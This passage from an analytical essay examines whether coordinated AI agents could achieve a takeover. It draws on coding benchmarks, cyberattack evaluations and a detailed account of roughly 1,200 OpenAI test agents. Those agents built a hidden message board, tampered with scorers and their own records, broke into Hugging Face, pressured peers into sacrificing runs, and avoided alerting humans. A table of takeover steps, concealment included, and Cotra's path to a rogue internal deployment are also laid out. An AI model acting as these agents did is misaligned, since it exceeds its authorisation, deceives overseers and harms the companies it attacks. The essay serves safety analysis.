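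Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps in two ways. AI companies can train models on tasks that software can score, and agents can check their own work as they go. He thinks the second effect is larger. He sees a much bigger gap between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only their trainers can check than between tasks that only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. So it would matter a great deal whether rogue agents could tell during the campaign that something had gone wrong.

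The long horizons apply only to a 50% chance of success. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days. That gap is far wider than the one Kwa and colleagues measured between 50% and 80%. Success on easily checked projects may depend less on their length than on whether they contain something the agents can't do, such as the 16-bit code in the case of Carlini's team.

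Greenblatt's own builds also fell well short of finished projects. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, or at most about a third of a project. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it lacked features and contained bugs. He spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going when they stopped before the work was done.

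He thinks the agents have poor taste and judgement in many fields, so they make bad choices when the right one isn't obvious. Their taste and judgement seemed to be improving much more slowly than their general skills. He partly made up for poor judgement by having the agents work far more thoroughly, which meant doing a lot of low-value work. He also expected large gains if a person gave the agents 15 minutes of advice a day, because many of their mistakes were obvious even to somebody who knew little about the project.

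### Results by project size

The engineers behind these builds chose their projects and reported them afterwards, so failures may have gone unreported. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with METR to develop a more systematic test called *MirrorCode*. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the manual and try some of the tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average and counts a program as solved only if the agent's version passes all of them.

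Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, and its best version failed only one of 2,001 tests. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours. Applying Greenblatt's factor of 20 to METR's 12-hour estimate for the slightly older Opus 4.6 gives 240 hours, which falls within that range.

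The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* (2026) reported that every model tested reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest, which Epoch AI thinks would take a person months. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks overall, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. On one large program, an agent worked for 19 days and spent $2,600.

Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, which is a good start for ordinary software. But an agent can't retry against tests it has never seen, so the remaining errors are often ones its own checks missed. The models may also have seen some of the original programs during training, though they solved some programs that showed no sign of this and failed on others that did.

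MirrorCode used one agent at a time, which summarised its earlier work whenever it ran out of context. These summaries were also a handoff through notes, and they evidently worked for projects that would take weeks of human labour. Nobody has published results from a well-organised team of agents attempting the same programs, which would show whether extra agents can overcome the failures on large ones.

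Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark, changed both the size of the tasks and the strictness of the grading. Experienced maintainers of open-source programs set the standards a change must meet before they would accept it. The model solutions change 89% more lines on average than in the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, and another model, SWE-2, dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%. Six models that had been within eight points of each other were now spread over 22 points.

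The drop can't be attributed to size alone, because graders also asked for more thorough and better designed work. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says that models still have trouble with what users leave unsaid and with the long-term effects of their changes. Both problems are hard to test for.

### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research has no tests to pass. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering in both cases, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

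There are only two cases, and researchers may judge an unfamiliar approach to their own question harshly. But the pattern matches what Greenblatt saw when he asked agents to improve something in AI development that people had already optimised heavily. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months of progress on the software projects. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

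Retrying also takes much more work when an expert has to judge each attempt. If a thousand agents each wrote a paper and a researcher needed a day to judge each one, the judging alone would take about four person-years. The researchers would also have to be better than the agents at recognising good work.

Mathematics is a partial exception because it depends on new ideas, but readers can check a proof. Zarov and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view that no number of people working on fragments could reach a deep insight, at least where they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how much of the problem any one agent had to understand.

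### Which parts of a takeover have a checker

Nobody has tested which parts of a takeover would let agents check their own work, so the answers in this table rest on general reasoning.

| Part of the campaign | What would show success? | How soon? | What would the check miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | A program runs on the server | Seconds | Whether the owner has noticed |
| Money | A payment arrives | Minutes to days | Whether the bank is investigating |
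| Intrusion | The agents can open the files | Seconds | Whether defenders are watching |
| Recruitment | The person does what they promised | Weeks or months | Whether they have told anyone |
| Physical industry | The machine works | Months | Whether a cheaper design would have worked |
| Concealment | Nothing does | Never | Everything, until somebody acts |
| Seizing power | People obey | Once, at the end | Nothing, but it comes too late |

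The tasks in the top three rows resemble software work, and agents could retry them thousands of times. But the checks test only whether a step achieved its immediate aim. A campaign also needs each step to go unnoticed, and its tests, unlike Bun's, would have to deal with opponents who have every reason to hide what they know. Security staff who discover an intruder sometimes leave the stolen access working so that they can watch. The agents' test would still pass, and they would go on building on a step that had already failed.

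Agents could at least watch for leaks from their own side, and training might reduce those leaks. After Zarov and colleagues trained their model on group rewards, its agents reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three scenarios, one about a takeover and the other about a cyberattack. But none of the agents took control from humans or joined the attack, so they were not hiding a plot of their own.

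Physical industry has clear tests, but they are slow and expensive. Twenty attempts at a line of code take minutes, while twenty attempts at a factory could take decades, or require twenty building sites if made at the same time. Greenblatt excludes parts of AI training from his easily checked category because testing a change to a full-scale training run also requires an expensive experiment.

Carlini's remedy for the kernel bug would rarely work in a campaign against people. He could replace most of the suspect parts with ones he knew were good, then run the whole thing again. If an official who had agreed to help backs out, the agents can't repeat the month with the same official and a different cover story. They might rehearse with copies of the model playing the official. Rehearsal can catch obvious mistakes, but agents that optimise against it may end up with a plan that works only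 on the copies, just as Sumner's agents made code compile by emptying it.

Rogue agents would also have to work without an engineer to correct them. Carlini wrote the test that got his team unstuck, Lin redesigned his team's organisation several times, and Sumner changed his loops whenever agents started satisfying the wrong goal. These interventions took little labour compared with the code the agents wrote, but each depended on somebody noticing that the whole group was going wrong. Agents may learn to do this for each other, but none of the three engineers describes a team that did it unprompted.

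## Computer attack campaigns carried out by AI agents

Some attacks on computer networks have had much less human supervision than the software builds, and in the largest one nobody directed the agents. Attacking a network is also more like a takeover than building a compiler is, because the network's owner wants the attack to fail.

### One agent and a chain of 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network and told agents to take control of it. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A single agent has to complete all the steps.

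In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, which is too close to Mythos Preview's result to rank the two. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

These rates are roughly what METR's horizon of at least 16 hours would suggest for a 20-hour task. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, increasing the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the chance of finishing from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

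An attacker who could run the first version ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and AISI didn't penalise actions that would have set off alarms.

### A campaign that people divided up

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, and said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a small number of them.

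People chose the targets and built the scaffold, which ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them separate technical tasks. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, for example to approve moving from examining a network to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take. Claude kept written records as it went, so the operators could resume an interrupted job. Anthropic also saw signs that the operators passed access on to other teams.

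Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A better scaffold might remove the first kind of error, since agents can test a login in seconds, but judging whether a document is secret is harder to automate.

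Only Anthropic has the records of the campaign, and some security researchers complained that it published too little technical detail for others to check its account. The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of how much the campaign depended on people. The few decisions that people kept, such as when to risk discovery, are among those where a mistake would do the most damage to a takeover attempt.

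### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Nobody made those decisions for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. They were taking a test called ExploitGym. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on it. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

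OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

All the agents installed software through the same internal service. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, discovered that it could leave short messages on the service, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

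Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra both work at METR. The three had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, and they believe the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The counts of agents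 and messages are therefore more reliable than the stories about who influenced whom. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, and it withheld the size of the agents' budgets.

### Limited budgets and successors

OpenAI gave each agent a fixed amount of computing, and some agents had enough to run for days. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself on the board. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over its research, so it compressed its notes into a file and posted the file in pieces.

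The successor learned from the notes that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of code, so it skipped that job. Within hours it was assigning work to other agents. This handoff was easier than most, because PHASEONE10841 kept running until at least the evening and could answer questions. The two were also very probably copies of the same model with the same task. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed far too cryptic without more context, perhaps because those agents were also copies with the same task.

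Budgets also determined which agents took risks. The agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, but submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could watch its own scoring. One agent realised that a run could leave behind a small program to send a report to the board. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July. Some got a signal back, but it showed little more than that the scorer had run.

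PHASEONE10841's successor then put a series of agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. The attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, a volunteer sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer, with technical help from at least half a dozen other agents. The work took about two days, and each attempt used up an agent. A single agent couldn't have done this, however long its horizon, because someone else had to read the report after the run ended.

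Volunteers were fairly easy to find because many agents had already seen the answer to their task by cheating, thought this had ruined their chance of passing, and believed they had little to lose. Recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early but gave in when others urged it to, reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero" and "sacrifice rational."

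Another volunteer deliberately tried to force its computing environment to restart and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. With 1,200 agents, it was worth losing one to keep the rest from making the same mistake.

### Assignments, parallel work and collisions

PHASEONE10841's successor sent hundreds of assignments. On 9 July it sent about 20% of the assignments on the board, but by 11 July its share had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators became active. Agents that received assignments often split them up and passed the parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. This hierarchy resembles the planners and workers that Cursor designed for its browser, though nobody designed this one. Many agents also chose work from the board themselves.

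Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents put most of their effort into three parallel projects, all aimed at getting passing scores on impossible tasks. One group tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier versions, another tried to alter the records of their own actions, and a third studied ways to tamper with the scoring. Agents could test many ideas in each project at once, and they recorded what they learned on the board.

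The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. A shared file could have an "owner", and agents could call for a "hold" or a "veto". In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate with a copy looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

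The rules also failed sometimes. One agent proposed a risky action and went ahead after giving the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that somebody had overwritten a shared file despite its hold. According to OpenAI, during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's programs kept blocking another team's queue, and the team complained that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

Agents could also give too much weight to each other's orders. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. It continued after another agent wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

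Reading the board took more and more effort. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, so an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used the mailbox. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first mailbox, and the idea slowly caught on. Of the messages the investigators could classify, about 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 were questions or requests, and fewer than 7,000 reported results.

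Other discoveries also happened more than once. At least three agents seem to have found a way to alter their own records before the agent whose method spread through the group. The investigators don't know why the earlier methods didn't spread, but the later agent posted working code with instructions, which the earlier agents don't seem to have done. If that was the reason, the group, like the relay players and coding teams, lost work because agents didn't write it down for others.

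### The attack on Hugging Face

The search for clues about the scorer led to the attack. PHASEONE10841 had noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records, but only approved users could open it. The main steps took place over about three days (times are in UTC).

| When | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 finds the restricted dataset and soon asks the board about access | |
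| 10 July, about 09:40 | Another agent finds working login details that people had left exposed on the internet | 26 hours |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers | 19 hours |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | A third agent runs its own commands on one of those servers | 11 hours |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |

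Each step in this part of the campaign depended on the one before, but agents could work in parallel within each step. Many could look for the next opening at once, and as soon as one found it, hundreds could use it. After a second agent confirmed the 04:40 discovery, participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. They spread out into what they called lanes, and a few, including the first agent to run commands on the servers, assigned others to particular lanes.

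If 700 agents had all worked on the attack from 06:00 on 11 July to 01:30 the next morning, they would have put in about 14,000 agent-hours, or seven person-years counting each agent-hour as a person-hour. The real total for that period was probably lower, because some agents joined late or left early.

It isn't clear how much of that labour was needed. Two agents made the three discoveries that made the rest possible, and having a few hundred fewer helpers might not have delayed them much. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones, mainly in the earlier projects on the board, that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They add that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. Finding out would require giving a single agent the same total budget, and nobody has published such a test.

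A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Models of leaks based on human behavior would have predicted a much greater chance of exposure among 700 participants. Some agents refused to take part, and a few sabotaged transfers of private data, but instead of telling a person, they objected on the board or left.

### A mistake that 1,200 agents shared

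The agents didn't need any of this to pass their test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

Extra agents didn't correct this error, because they had the same paper and drew the same conclusion. They also couldn't easily test it, since submitting the calculated flag would have ended an agent's run without showing it the result. Reports left by volunteers might eventually have settled the question, but they hadn't done so in five days.

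The attack produced little that the agents wanted. The investigators' AI agents classified 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as having expressed interest in the scorer. PHASEONE10841's successor hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also host the programs used in the test. It assigned agents to check, but they found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest. A group that can break into a company in three days can still spend those days on the wrong problem, and a takeover would offer many more chances to make that mistake.

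### How the campaign ended, and what outlasted it

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

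Later agents were able to use what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model, working on a separate test, found material that earlier agents had stored in the shared software service and used it to regain administrator access to that service, according to OpenAI's technical report. No agent had briefed them. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the company connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face and began shutting it down. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents took over earlier work, undetected for weeks.

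Training may also have passed on the agents' inclination to build message boards, even though the messages themselves were gone. OpenAI's agents first left messages on 12 May, during training. An outage and rebuild of the service in early July erased an earlier board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Their model had trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Cleaning shared files would not prevent a handoff through training.

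The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days from the first working login details to the lockout. The new board was in use for about twelve days, and improvised communication among OpenAI's agents went back ten weeks.

### How close was this to a takeover?

Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, compared the incident with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited their own tests or opened answer files. She wrote that, relative to those cases, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found more than a thousand working together on projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes".

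Her estimate covers both what the agents could do and what they were inclined to do. She cited the scale, the agents' cooperation, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals were, and their deceptiveness. She thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and she expected the best agents to be capable of that within six months.

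She then described how the hidden agents could go on to take over from inside the company. They would recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's security and monitoring. The company would hand more and more of its work to AI, until the rogue agents controlled its operations and the development of its next models. By then governments and armies might depend entirely on those systems, so the agents could seize power by force.

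As in Greenblatt's story, people would keep supplying what the agents needed. But this path doesn't show that short-horizon agents would be enough, because its later stages depend on stronger models. The path also depends on the agents staying hidden for months, and Cotra acknowledged that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. She thought they easily could have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

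One reader of her essay listed ways in which AI might take over, from engineered pathogens to a sudden coup by robots, and thought most of them would not be possible within six months. Another replied that, as they understood her, the six months applied only to the first step, the rogue deployment. A third doubted that the agents had gone "rogue" at all. In this reader's view, the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer all helped them do so.

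OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" but also an outlier, which it attributed to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cited impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages between agents that drew them away from their assignments. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards its customers' agents have. When it later added the instructions and software used in its products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could drop more than a hundredfold.

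That is a large reduction, although OpenAI is reporting on its own safeguards. The reduction may matter less for a group of agents than for a single agent. A hundredfold drop would leave about seven attackers out of 700, and in July one request for help was enough to start the board. But the seven would find fewer others willing to join them.

Cotra's 50% isn't based on a defined measure, so nobody can check it. It is more useful to ask whether the remaining distance to a takeover is mostly a matter of greater scale, cooperation and persistence. If it is, she may be right that it could shrink quickly. The July attack provides much less evidence about several other things that a takeover would need.

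### What the case lacks

The agents had no goal beyond passing the scorer. The test gave them a common purpose because hundreds of them were stuck on tasks they couldn't solve and wanted the same trick. They had no plan for Hugging Face once they were inside, and many hoped only to find something interesting to share. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic checks, but only rarely and weakly about how to hide from people. For a takeover, agents with different tasks would need to share a purpose and keep it after their tests were over.

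They also faced no early opposition. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents using the software service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't realise what the board meant. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When Hugging Face responded, the agents lost their access, and some of those still running decided to wait.

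The agents did not have to win anyone over. One found that it could send email and proposed to the board politely asking a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The group therefore never attempted the kind of step that would begin a takeover with human allies. It also did no physical work, and OpenAI paid for all the computing.

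Finally, the campaign lasted only a few days. That was long enough to show that agents can pass on notes, replace a missing owner and settle some of their conflicts, but not whether a group can keep to a plan for months while its members come and go. When the coordinators stopped on 12 July, no other agent took over the attack at anything like its former scale. On 13 July, however, another agent began to coordinate the remaining ones, and they turned back to OpenAI's own software service.
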